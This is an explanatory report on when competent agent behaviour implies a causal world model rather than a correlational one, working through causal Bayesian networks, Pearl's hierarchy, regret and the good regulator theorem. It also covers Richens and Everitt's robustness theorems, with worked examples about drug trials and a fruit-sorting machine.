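# When competent behavior guarantees a causal rather than a correlational world model

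## What separates a causal world model from a correlational one?

A world model is information from which one can predict how an environment behaves. An agent is any person, animal or machine that chooses actions based on what it observes. It may store a world model explicitly, as a chess program stores the rules of chess, or it may act in ways from which an observer could reconstruct one. A correlational model lets one predict one thing from another as long as the environment runs as it did when the agent learned about it. A causal model also lets one predict what happens when someone intervenes to change part of the environment. For example, someone who knows only how often low barometer readings and storms occur together can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but can't work out that pushing the needle back up won't affect the weather.

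Many agents perform well using correlations alone. Researchers in causal inference and machine learning have begun to use proofs to determine whether such agents can keep performing well across many tasks or after conditions change. In a central result, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. How much this result implies depends on how we define "causal model", "performs well", "changes", and "learned".

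The phrase "world model" does not settle whether a model is causal or correlational. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Researchers use it for predictors, video generators and simulators, and even an agent's rule for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, object that the label conflates a predictor of what comes next, a compressed representation of the current state, and a causal model.

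### Observing and intervening

The standard formal version of a causal model starts from a Bayesian network, which is a compact way of writing down a probability distribution over several variables. The network has a graph, whose arrows run from variable to variable without ever forming a loop. It also has a table for each variable, with the probability of each of its values given the values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

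P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × P(v₂ | pa₂) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable Vᵢ.

Nothing in this definition requires the arrows to mean causation. Any distribution over more than one variable has several valid Bayesian networks, as *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) explains, because one can factor it in several orders. A network earns the name *causal* when it also gives the right answers about interventions. An intervention, written do(X = x), is an outside change that sets X to the value x and cuts it off from its usual causes. In a causal Bayesian network, the *truncated factorization formula* gives the result of any such change:

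P(v | do(x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable that the intervention does not set

for states v in which X has the value x, and zero for all others. In words: delete the table for X, write in the forced value, and leave every other table exactly as it was. That last step is a substantial assumption about the world, since it means that forcing one part of a system does not disturb the machinery of the rest. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) lists the formula's other names, "g-formula" and "manipulated density", which readers will meet in statistics.

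Two coins illustrate the difference. Suppose X is a fair coin and Y matches X with probability 0.8. In 100 trials, both show 1 about 40 times, both show 0 about 40 times, and each kind of mismatch occurs about 10 times. One network that fits these numbers has the arrow X → Y, where X is a fair toss and a conditional probability table gives Y an 80% chance of matching X. Another has the arrow Y → X, with the roles of X and Y swapped. Both networks give the same joint distribution, so passive observation can't favor one over the other, no matter how much data is collected.

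If X is forced to 1, the two networks give different probabilities for Y. In the first, deleting the table for X leaves P(Y = 1 | X = 1) unchanged, so Y is 1 with probability 0.8. In the second, deleting that table removes the link between X and Y, so Y is still a fair coin toss and is 1 with probability 0.5. A third structure, in which X copies a hidden fair coin exactly and Y copies it eight times in ten, also fits the observations.

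| Structure | Chance of Y = 1 after seeing X = 1 | Chance of Y = 1 after do(X = 1) | Chance of X = 1 after do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden coin causes both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hidden coin is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither causes the other. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) uses a broader definition, in which the effect of T on Y is confounded whenever P(y | t) differs from P(y | do(T = t)). The second row of the table would also be confounded under that definition, even though it has no common cause. The rest of this report uses the narrower definition.

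Confounders matter most to an agent that learns from records of other people's actions. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate this with a hypothetical drug. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70 percent of the resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive. Physicians mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which in this population occurs only among the resistant. The drug therefore looks effective in the records, where 74 percent of those who took it survived, against 32 percent of those who did not. But only 25 percent would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40 percent if no one did. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, get the same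 reversal with age as the confounder. The worse treatment looks better because physicians give the better one to the oldest patients, who recover under neither.

A model that predicts what happens next from the present state and the action is not necessarily causal. According to Kori and Russo, its prediction is also correct for an action imposed from outside if the actions in the data were random or the recorded state includes every common cause of action and outcome, provided the data include the action in every relevant state. Otherwise, they write, "it is only a predictive conditional."

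### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do-notation, sorts questions about the world into three levels. The examples here are paraphrased from *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018). Association questions, such as what a symptom tells me about a disease, have answers of the form P(y | x). Intervention questions, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin, have answers of the form P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache, concern what would have happened had things gone differently, given what did happen. With information from one level, one can answer questions at lower levels, but generally not at higher ones.

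In the drug example, the 74 percent is an association and the 25 percent is the result of an intervention. A question at the third level is how many of the patients who died without the drug would have survived with it. Bareinboim and colleagues compute about 2 percent. No experiment could produce that figure directly, because nobody can go back and give those patients the drug.

A causal Bayesian network stops at the second level, interventions, and doesn't in general determine counterfactuals. Suppose half of all patients recover with a certain treatment and half recover without it. The treatment might have no effect on anyone, or it might cure every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent the recovery of every patient who would otherwise have recovered. The network's probability tables are the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires a *structural causal model*,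 in which each variable is a function of its causes and of background factors particular to the individual. The theorems on competent agents mostly concern causal Bayesian networks, so they establish that an agent knows the effects of interventions but leave open whether it can answer counterfactual questions.

### Policy, utility and regret

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. It may involve chance, in which case it gives a probability for each action. Utility is the quantity that scores the agent's decisions, and regret, usually written δ, is the expected utility the agent loses compared with the best possible policy in the same conditions:

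δ = (expected utility of the best policy) − (expected utility of the agent's policy)

If each survivor in the drug example counts as one unit of utility and the agent can see each patient's blood pressure, the best policy is to treat only those with high blood pressure. This saves about 47 percent of patients, based on figures from Bareinboim and colleagues. Treating everyone then has a regret of 0.22, and treating no one has a regret of 0.07. The physicians, who follow the best rule nine times in ten, save about 44 percent and have a regret of 0.03. Regret is measured against the best result anyone could achieve with the same observations, so it reflects competence and not the difficulty of the task. For example, an agent that guesses the flips of a fair coin is wrong half the time but has zero regret, because no other policy would do better.

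Regret also ties behavior to causal knowledge, as the two coins show. An agent that sees X can either bet that Y matches X, receiving 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or decline and receive 0.6 for certain. In the undisturbed world the agent should bet, whichever way the arrow runs, because the bet is worth 0.8 on average. If someone then forces X to 1 and tells the agent, the best choice depends on the arrow's direction. If X causes Y, the bet is still worth 0.8, so declining has a regret of 0.2. If Y causes X, the bet is worth only 0.5, so betting has a regret of 0.1. Anyone who knows the payoffs and knows that the agent has zero regret can therefore learn the arrow's direction from the agent's choice.

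### Distribution shifts as interventions

Forcing X to 1 is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which an agent trained and those in which it acts. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes causal assumptions as claims about how a model behaves under the type of shift that follows an intervention. Richens and Everitt build their theorem on the same idea. They represent a shift as a change to one or more tables of the causal network that leaves the others unchanged.

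The theorem covers *local interventions*, which change a variable's value by applying a function that depends on no other variable. The function can fix the value, as when a sensor is stuck at 1, or transform it, as when a sensor's crossed wires swap 0 and 1 or an object moves two meters to the left. The theorem also covers mixtures, in which chance determines which local intervention takes place. Adding random noise to a measurement, for example, is a mixture of many small displacements. The theorem uses only local interventions because one can specify them without knowing the causal graph, so it does not assume the causal knowledge it is supposed to derive. By contrast, changing how Y responds to X presupposes that X is not an effect of Y, since otherwise the new arrow would close a loop.

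Some shifts are poorly described as interventions. Selection bias, for example, changes which cases reach the agent. Suppose someone tosses two independent fair coins repeatedly and records only the tosses with at least one head. In the record, a tail on the first coin guarantees a head on the second, although nobody interfered with either coin. Richens and Everitt point out that mixtures of interventions can reproduce any distribution over a fixed set of variables, including this one. But such a mixture would override the coins, when the person only chose which tosses to record. A change in the set of variables doesn't fit either. When a household robot trained in homes without pets meets its first dog, its old graph has no node for the dog on which an intervention could act. Richens and Everitt's theorem also leaves out changes in the utility function, which give the agent a new task in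 the old environment.

### Three senses of having a world model

Suppose the betting agent chooses correctly after every intervention. One could then make at least three claims about it, which people often confuse: that one can compute a causal model from its behavior, that one can read such a model from its internal workings, and that the agent uses the model when it decides.

The first claim is the one in the coin example. Richens and Everitt call the policy of a sufficiently robust agent "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, meaning that either can be worked out from the other. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues in the same way for agents that can reach many goals, using a procedure that takes only the policy as input. A claim of this kind holds whatever the agent is made of, even if the agent is just a long list with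 an entry for every possible intervention.

To say that a neural network contains a world model, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, require a simple function, typically a linear one, that maps the network's internal activity to a simplified state of the world. Perfect performance is not enough, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. Finding such a function is not always significant either. Simple statistics on which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so a map inside a language model may have come from the data. Their criteria also cover only the present state of the world and leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network could meet the criteria and still lack a causal model.

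A network can contain a model that its later stages of computation don't use. To show that the network uses the model, researchers have to alter it and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues cite a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked the writer's sentiment. The network produced negative text when researchers fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Li and colleagues call a representation with such an effect a "causal world model". Their "causal" describes the representation's effect on the output, and the representation itself may encode only correlations. In this report, a causal world model is a model *of* causes, whether or not anything uses it.

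The theorems prove only that a world model is present in the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they don't prove that the agent uses the model for planning, or anything about what the agent "knows". An agent may also have learned an accurate model but plan badly with it. Its regret is then high, so the theorems can't establish that it has the model, though inspecting its internals might still reveal it.

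## When can an agent perform well without a causal model?

An agent with no causal model can perform as well as possible, and this is easiest when conditions never change.

### A fixed distribution

Suppose a machine sorts fruit, half of it ripe, and scores a point whenever it ships a ripe fruit or stores an unripe one. Its color sensor judges ripeness correctly 90 percent of the time. The machine can also detect which crate each fruit arrives in. Pickers put ripe fruit in red crates and unripe fruit in blue ones, and misplace one fruit in a hundred, so a machine that goes by the crate alone scores 99 percent. If the sensor and the pickers err independently, the crate is right 11 times out of 12 when the crate and the sensor disagree. The best policy is therefore to ignore the sensor and go by the crate, which gives zero regret.

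Crate color is a spurious correlate. It predicts the right action without affecting ripeness, and it stops being predictive if someone interferes with the crates. Suppose the pickers run short of crates and start using whichever is nearest. Crate color becomes random, and the machine's score drops to 50 percent. Using the sensor would still score 90 percent, so the machine's regret rises from zero to 0.4. Its earlier record could not have revealed this weakness, because a machine with an accurate model of why the crates matched the fruit would also have used crate color.

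### One policy for every environment

Testing an agent under many conditions reveals little if the same policy is best in all of them. Richens and Everitt exclude such tasks from their theorem by assuming domain dependence, which means that the best policy must differ between at least two probability distributions over the environment. They identify two kinds of task that fail this condition, apart from those in which the agent's decision makes no difference.

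In some tasks, one action is best whatever the state of the world. If storing a fruit costs more than any fruit is worth, the machine should ship everything, and it can do so without knowing anything about fruit. In other tasks, the agent observes everything that affects the utility. With a perfect ripeness sensor, the machine should ship whatever the sensor shows is ripe, in any season and from any orchard. It doesn't need to know what makes fruit ripen, or how crates relate to ripeness, unless the sensor fails and the machine has to infer ripeness from something else.

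The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) that intelligence in general can work without an explicit representation of the world. Richens and colleagues summarize his view as holding that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior can emerge from a loop of perceiving and acting. For example, a robot can cross a crowded room without a map by turning away from whatever is close in front of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

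Such examples show that some competent behavior, though not necessarily all, needs no explicit model. The robot succeeds because its sensors provide all the information it needs for the next step. If it were sent to a kitchen it couldn't see, it would have little information to act on. Brooks also objected only to explicit representations, and a world model can be implicit in a policy.

### The good regulator theorem

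Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that models are unavoidable in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, published two decades before Brooks's work. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. They concluded that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment, but they proved something much weaker.

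In their setup, the system is in a random state s, the regulator responds with an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy of the outcomes is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes become more spread out. The best regulator minimizes this entropy.

In any given state, all the actions the best regulator might take lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting probability toward the action whose outcome is already more common overall would concentrate the outcomes and lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be the best. One can therefore keep one action for each state and drop the others without changing the outcomes. The regulator's action is then a function of the system's state, r = h(s), which Conant and Ashby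 call a model of the system. They acknowledge that a regulator that picks at random among equivalent actions can be just as successful without being a model, but they consider it "unnecessarily complex".

But a function can have the same value everywhere. Suppose that closing a valve keeps the water in a tank level, whatever the pressure in the pipe outside. A regulator that always keeps the valve closed achieves zero entropy and satisfies the theorem, but its behavior carries no information about the pressure. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, sees no sense in calling such a regulator a model. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. Harwood borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, which would score very well by this measure.

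Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the paper's title and summary possibly "the most misleading" he has seen in mathematics. He notes that a regulator that merely copies the system's state would count as a model of it. The paper's proof also assumes that the regulator already knows the state, so it has nothing to infer. Wentworth's modest repair gives the regulator only evidence about the state and requires it to maximize expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it had first worked out the probability of each state from the evidence, though it need not do so. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also drops the assumption that the state and the action fully determine the outcome.

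Virgo and colleagues prove a version that covers every regulator, including those that see only part of their environment. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, the agent and its environment together stay within a set of acceptable states forever. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany that internal state while regulation continues. As the agent acts and receives sensor readings, these beliefs change the way a consistent reasoner's would, except that the agent may forget things.

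Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model can be trivial, and say that it belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether an agent has learned anything. Richens and colleagues make a similar objection to theorems like that of the statistician Leonard Savage, which show that an agent with consistent enough preferences acts as if it were maximizing expected utility under some set of beliefs. Such beliefs may fit even an agent that acts purely at random.

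### Immediate goals

Richens and colleagues ask instead what an observer could learn about the real environment from an agent's choices. They describe the environment by its transition model, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the action taken. They prove that an agent that can reach goals with many steps reveals an approximation of this model, but that an optimal *myopic* agent, which pursues only immediate outcomes, does not. For any set of target states, a myopic agent picks the action most likely to lead to one of them at the next step. Even if an observer knows its choice for every set of targets, every transition probability could still have any value from 0 to 1.

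The proof uses an environment in which the agent's actions don't affect the probability of moving from one state to another. Every choice is then optimal, including those the observer has seen. This is true whatever the probabilities are, so the observer can't use the choices to rule out any value for them.

For example, suppose an agent wants a light to come on and can press button A or button B. It presses A. A might work 90 percent of the time and B 20 percent, or both might work 1 percent of the time.

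The observer can still infer from the choice that A is at least as likely to work as B, which rules out a 20 percent chance for A and a 90 percent chance for B. But the observer can't bound either probability on its own. So a myopic agent may need to know which action is better, but not how likely any action is to succeed.

### What one optimal policy reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much information an optimal policy contains. They consider an environment with n states and m actions. The agent sees the current state and always takes the same action in the same state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. An observer starts out knowing nothing about the transition model and treats all possible models as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy earns the most reward. As long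 as the reward is not the same in every state, this gives the observer exactly

n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment.

The proof relies on two facts. First, almost every environment has a single best policy, since ties require exact coincidences among the probabilities. Second, each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. For any two policies, swapping the consequences of their actions wherever they choose differently turns every environment in which one policy is best into an environment in which the other is best, and it preserves the volume of the set of environments. The mⁿ policies therefore divide the space of environments into mⁿ equal parts. Learning which part contains the real environment provides log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information.

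An optimal policy provides little information compared with what a full transition model contains. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits, but the model has 1,900 independent probabilities. That is about one bit for every 41 probabilities, each of which would take several bits to specify even roughly.

The result is the same whether the agent maximizes its total reward over a fixed period, a sum that discounts later rewards, or its long-run average reward. It even holds for an agent that looks only one step ahead, provided it could start in any state. The two-button example shows that this is compatible with the theorem about myopic agents. Suppose the light is either on or off, and the observer initially considers every probability of success equally likely for each button. Learning that A is the better button in the present state eliminates half of the possible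 pairs of probabilities, which provides one bit of information. The observer's estimate for A rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and its estimate for B falls to 1/3, but either probability could still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Under these assumptions, a constant policy is as informative as any other. An observer who learns that pressing A is optimal in every state can rule out all environments in which another policy would have been better. The information comes from knowing that the policy is optimal, not from the policy's complexity. An observer who already expected A to be the better button would learn less. The theorem requires the policy to be exactly optimal, and Harwood and colleagues leave policies with some regret to future work.

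### Why variety matters

A single reward function determines only one best action per state. Wentworth's more ambitious repair of the good regulator theorem shows how a variety of tasks can force an agent to store more than that. His regulator first receives data about the system and stores as little of it as it can. It then learns which decision it has to make, and must decide optimally using what it stored.

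Suppose the data are evidence about whether it will rain. If the decision is always whether to accept an even bet on rain, the regulator only needs to store whether rain is more likely than not. But if the bet could be offered at any price, the regulator has to store the probability itself. For example, if a ticket that pays a dollar when it rains costs 65 cents, the regulator should buy it when the chance of rain is 70 percent and refuse it when the chance is 60 percent. Wentworth proves a general version of this, assuming that whenever two sets of data support different probabilities, the best choice differs for at least one of the possible decisions. The least that the regulator can store is then equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states, given the data.

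Even this is not a causal model. The fruit-sorting machine could store the exact probability of ripeness given each crate color, and use it to make the best bet at any price, until someone interfered with the crates. Training it to handle such interference requires changing the crates as well as the bets.

Suppose the pickers choose crates at random for one fruit in five, without telling the machine which. Crate color is then right only 89.2 percent of the time, so the machine does best by using the sensor. Its score falls from 99 to 90 percent, but stays at 90 percent even if the pickers later choose every crate at random. If the pickers instead never made a mistake, a machine that used crate color would score 100 percent, then drop to 50 percent once the crates were random. How much an agent's competence guarantees about its world model therefore depends on the variety of conditions or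 goals it can handle, rather than its score in one of them.

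## What must an agent know to stay competent when the environment is altered?

The fruit-sorting machine lost its near-perfect score as soon as the pickers changed how they chose crates. Training could prepare the machine for that change, but it might then fail when the sensor got dirty or the harvest came early. According to Richens and Everitt, an agent can keep its regret low under every change of this kind only if it knows the causal network behind its task, including the parts it can't observe. They prove this by showing how an observer could reconstruct the network from the agent's decisions.

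### The decision task

Richens and Everitt describe a task with a *causal influence diagram*, a causal Bayesian network with one node for the agent's decision and one for its utility. The other nodes are *chance variables*, which describe the environment. Arrows into the decision come from the variables the agent can observe, and arrows into the utility come from everything that directly affects it. The diagram doesn't include a probability table for the decision, because the agent's policy supplies those probabilities.

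In a talk on the paper, Richens and Everitt give the example of a medical assistant that diagnoses users based on their symptoms and whether they take painkillers. It earns utility when its diagnosis is correct. Taking painkillers is a sign of disease in the training data, but not after an intervention such as a doctor prescribing them for recurring headaches.

Richens and Everitt describe how an agent responds to such changes with a *policy oracle*, a function that takes an intervention as input and returns the policy the agent would follow in the altered environment. The interventions are the local ones described earlier and all their mixtures, on any of the chance variables. Richens and Everitt also let the observer hide some of the agent's inputs. A policy oracle is optimal if all its policies have zero regret, and δ-optimal if none has regret above δ.

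The theorems rest on two assumptions about the task. The first is that the decision affects utility directly, not by changing the environment. This holds for diagnosing a disease, which doesn't alter the disease, but not for steering a car. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to decisions that do change the environment. The second assumption is domain dependence, introduced in the last section, which excludes tasks where one policy is best in every environment. It implies that, for any decision the agent makes, the observer can find a state of the world in which a different decision would be better.

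Theorem 1 shows that, for almost all tasks that meet the two assumptions, a perfect agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint probability distribution of the utility's *ancestors*. A variable is an ancestor if a chain of arrows leads from it to the utility. Richens and Everitt present the result as a more precise, causal version of Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. A regulator that always does the same thing satisfies the earlier theorem, but the domain dependence assumption excludes it here.

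### From decisions to probabilities

Suppose a sorting machine has no color sensor and can't see the crates. It has to ship or store each fruit knowing only what someone has done to the orchard. Let Y be 0 if the fruit is ripe and 1 if it is unripe, and let D be 0 if the machine ships the fruit and 1 if it stores it. The utility is 1 if D equals Y and 0 otherwise. Nets shade some of the trees. Let X be 0 for a tree without a net and 1 for a tree with one. In this orchard,

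P(X = 0) = 0.5

P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = 0.8

P(Y = 0 | do(X = 1)) = 0.3

so half the trees have nets, and a net lowers the chance that a fruit is ripe from 80 to 30 percent. An observer doesn't know these numbers, or even whether nets affect ripeness. But the observer knows the utility function and the list of variables, and can find out what the machine would do after any intervention. The machine is optimal, so it ships whenever the fruit is more likely ripe than not.

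The observer starts with do(X = 0), which means removing any net. The machine ships, so the fruit must be ripe more than half the time. To find out how much more, the observer needs an intervention after which shipping would be wrong. The utility function reveals one: remove the net and also replace the fruit with an unripe one, do(X = 0, Y = 1). The observer then mixes the two. With probability q, someone only removes the net, and with probability 1 − q, someone also replaces the fruit. The machine knows q but not which of the two happened. The fruit is now ripe with probability 0.8q, and the machine ships if

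0.8q > 0.5, or q > 0.625.

By trying different values of q, the observer finds that the machine stores the fruit when q is below 0.625 and ships it when q is above. (The simplified proof in the paper's appendix reverses this inequality, but its formula for the switching point is correct.) At the switching point, the two decisions are equally good, so the fruit is ripe half the time. This probability of one half equals q times the probability the observer wants, so the wanted probability is 1/(2q) = 1/1.25 = 0.8.

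Next, the observer puts a net on the tree. The machine stores the fruit, so this time the observer mixes do(X = 1), used with probability q, with do(X = 1, Y = 0), in which someone replaces the fruit with a ripe one. The fruit in this mixture is unripe with probability 0.7q, and the machine switches when q is about 0.714. The same formula gives a 0.7 probability that the fruit is unripe under do(X = 1), and so 0.3 that it is ripe.

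Adding or removing a net changes the chance of ripeness, so X causes Y. Otherwise the two tests would have given the same number.

The observer still needs to know how common the nets are. With probability q, nobody touches the orchard, and otherwise someone replaces the fruit with an unripe one. The machine switches at about 0.909, so a fruit in the undisturbed orchard is ripe with probability 0.55. If p is the proportion of trees without nets, then

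0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.55

and p is 0.5. The observer has reconstructed the whole causal model, although the machine never stated a probability and never saw a net or a fruit.

This is not trivial, even if an agent that responds correctly to every intervention must know what interventions do. The machine's decisions reveal only which option is better. Without mixtures, they would show only that one probability is above a half and the other below. If the probabilities had been 0.8 and 0.6, the machine would have shipped in both cases, and the observer would not have learned that nets matter. By varying the weight q, which plays the same role as the ticket price in the rain bet from the last section, the observer can turn a series of yes-or-no decisions into a number.

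Bareinboim and colleagues proved that observations almost never determine the effects of all interventions. Richens and Everitt's result doesn't follow from this theorem either, because an agent only needs to know which decision is best and could in principle find good policies without knowing all those effects. Richens and Everitt show that all the effects can be worked out from the best decisions taken together.

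### Larger environments

The same procedure works for other utilities. Suppose decision d₁ is better than d₂ by an amount A in the environment that the observer wants to study, and d₂ is better than d₁ by an amount B in the comparison state. At the switching point, the two advantages cancel:

qA = (1 − q)B, so A = B(1 − q)/q.

The observer can read B from the utility function and find q by experiment, which leaves A as the only unknown. In the first orchard test, B is 1 and q is 0.625, so A is 0.6, the difference between an 80 percent and a 20 percent chance of being right.

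In a larger network, the observer works backward from the utility. It first finds the probability tables of the variables that affect the utility directly, then those of their causes, and so on. At each step, the observer fixes every variable outside the chain from the variable under study to the utility. If the variable under study has many values, a local intervention leaves one of them alone and turns all the others into a single second value. Only one unknown probability then remains, and the observer can calculate it from A because the tables further down the chain are already known. Repeating this for different settings of the other variables fills in the table. The variable's direct causes are those whose settings change its probabilities.

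Some variables, such as crate color for the original machine, affect the utility only through what the agent sees. The observer studies such a variable by hiding all the agent's other inputs. A machine that is robust in the theorem's sense must therefore know how pickers match crates to fruit, even though crate color is only a spurious correlate. The theorem leaves out variables that affect neither the utility nor anything the agent observes, such as the color of the pickers' gloves.

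The theorem holds for "almost all" tasks in the sense that a task drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Once the diagram is fixed, a task is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 (the entries in the probability tables and the values of the utility), so it is a point in a cube with many dimensions. The exceptions satisfy some polynomial equation, and the solutions of such an equation have zero volume in the cube, just as a line in a square has zero area.

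For example, suppose the machine also earns half a point on every sunny day, whatever it does, and sunshine has no effect on ripeness. The weather then affects the utility but not which decision is better, so a machine can be optimal without knowing how often the sun shines. This is an exception because the bonus is exactly the same for shipping and storing. Randomly chosen bonuses would be unlikely to match, but people who design tasks often choose payoffs like this deliberately. Near-exceptions also matter, because if the two bonuses differed by 0.01, a machine could ignore the weather and incur at most 0.01 in regret.

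### Agents that make mistakes

Theorem 2 covers agents with some regret. If an agent's regret is at most δ after every mixture of local interventions, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's policies. The error in each of the model's probabilities is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

Suppose the orchard machine's regret can be as high as 0.08. In the first test, shipping is better than storing by 1.6q − 1. The machine must choose the better option when the two differ by more than 0.08, but it can choose either when they differ by less. It may therefore switch at any q between 0.575 and 0.675. The observer, who still calculates 1/(2q), will get an estimate between 0.74 and 0.87 instead of exactly 0.8. The other two tests become less precise in the same way.

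| Probability | True value | Where the machine may switch | Observer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y = 0 given do(X = 0)) | 0.8 | 0.575 to 0.675 | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| P(Y = 0 given do(X = 1)) | 0.3 | 0.657 to 0.771 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| P(X = 0) | 0.5 | 0.836 to 0.982 | 0.30 to 0.72 |

The last row has the widest range because the observer calculates P(X = 0) from the other two estimates, and their errors add to its own. In a longer chain of causes, the errors could grow further at each step. However, the errors shrink as the regret shrinks. For a machine with a regret of at most 0.04, the first range would narrow to between 0.77 and 0.83.

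The first two ranges are far apart, so even this imperfect machine must respond to the nets. But suppose a net lowered the chance of ripeness only from 0.8 to 0.75. The best switching points without and with a net would then be 0.625 and 0.667. A machine that ignored nets and always switched at 0.65 would have a regret of at most 0.04. The observer couldn't tell whether the machine knew about this weak effect, and the machine wouldn't need to know. Richens and Everitt's procedure leaves out any arrow whose apparent effect could be due to the agent's mistakes. The reconstructed graph may therefore lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

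These calculations assume that the machine doesn't choose at random. A machine that tossed a weighted coin could occasionally make a clearly wrong decision while keeping its expected regret below 0.08. An observer who saw the probabilities could use its more likely decision instead, but the range of possible switching points would be twice as wide. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) describes the restriction to deterministic policies as one of two strong conditions in Richens and Everitt's result. The other is that the regret bound must hold in the worst case, so an agent that did well after most interventions but badly after a few would not satisfy it, even if it did well on average.

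Richens and Everitt tested their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, with a causal arrow between the variables in a random direction. The utilities were random numbers between 0 and 1. The simulated agent chose the better option unless the worse one was within the regret bound, in which case it picked at random. When the bound was 30 percent of the difference in expected utility between the two options before any intervention, the procedure found the correct causal structure in about 90 percent of the environments. Guessing the arrow's direction would have been right half the time.

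So the procedure can tolerate fairly large mistakes, at least in small environments. The simulation didn't test how errors accumulate along a chain, because both hidden variables affected the utility directly. Richens and Everitt also calculated the agent's best decisions from the true model rather than training an agent, so the simulation doesn't show whether training would produce one robust enough for the theorem to apply.

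### From the model back to the policy

Low regret under interventions requires an approximate causal model, and Theorem 3 proves the converse, that such a model is enough to achieve low regret. Given a causal model that includes all common causes, one can calculate the best policy after any intervention, including one that changes how a variable responds to its causes. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret is at most roughly proportional to the error.

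The model works for other utility functions too. Suppose the farmer puts nets on 90 percent of the trees. The three probabilities from the orchard imply that 35 percent of the fruit will be ripe, so the machine should store the fruit. But if shipping a ripe fruit earned two points instead of one, the machine should ship, because shipping would earn an average of 0.70 points per fruit and storing would earn 0.65.

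It follows that an agent's optimal policies for one utility, across all interventions, contain enough information to find the optimal policies for every other utility over the same variables. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how training on a narrow objective can produce general competence, though this suggestion is more speculative than the theorems. A machine that stored its decisions in a long list would contain the same information, but it couldn't use it to pursue a new goal unless it also did the calculations an observer would need to work out the new policies from the list.

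### How demanding are the assumptions?

The most demanding condition is robustness to interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt use the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received some treatment. The treatment cures certain diseases and causes side effects, each with some probability, so it is a mixture of interventions on variables the doctor can't see. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and their symptoms are related.

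Good doctors can decide well after many real treatments. But the theorem also requires good decisions after interventions that no treatment could produce, such as swapping high and low blood pressure in every patient. It doesn't establish that a doctor who would decide badly after such a swap has a complete causal model. The procedure also needs a very large number of interventions, because it fills in the table for one variable by setting the other variables to every possible combination of values. Twenty variables with two values each have about a million combinations.

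The observer must also know the utility function. Suppose the observer believes that each correct decision in the orchard earns one point, but shipping a ripe fruit really earns two. The machine then ships whenever the chance of ripeness is above a third. If it switches at 0.625, the true probability of ripeness without a net is about 0.53, but the observer will calculate 0.8. Decisions depend on both beliefs and payoffs, so the observer can't infer one without knowing the other.

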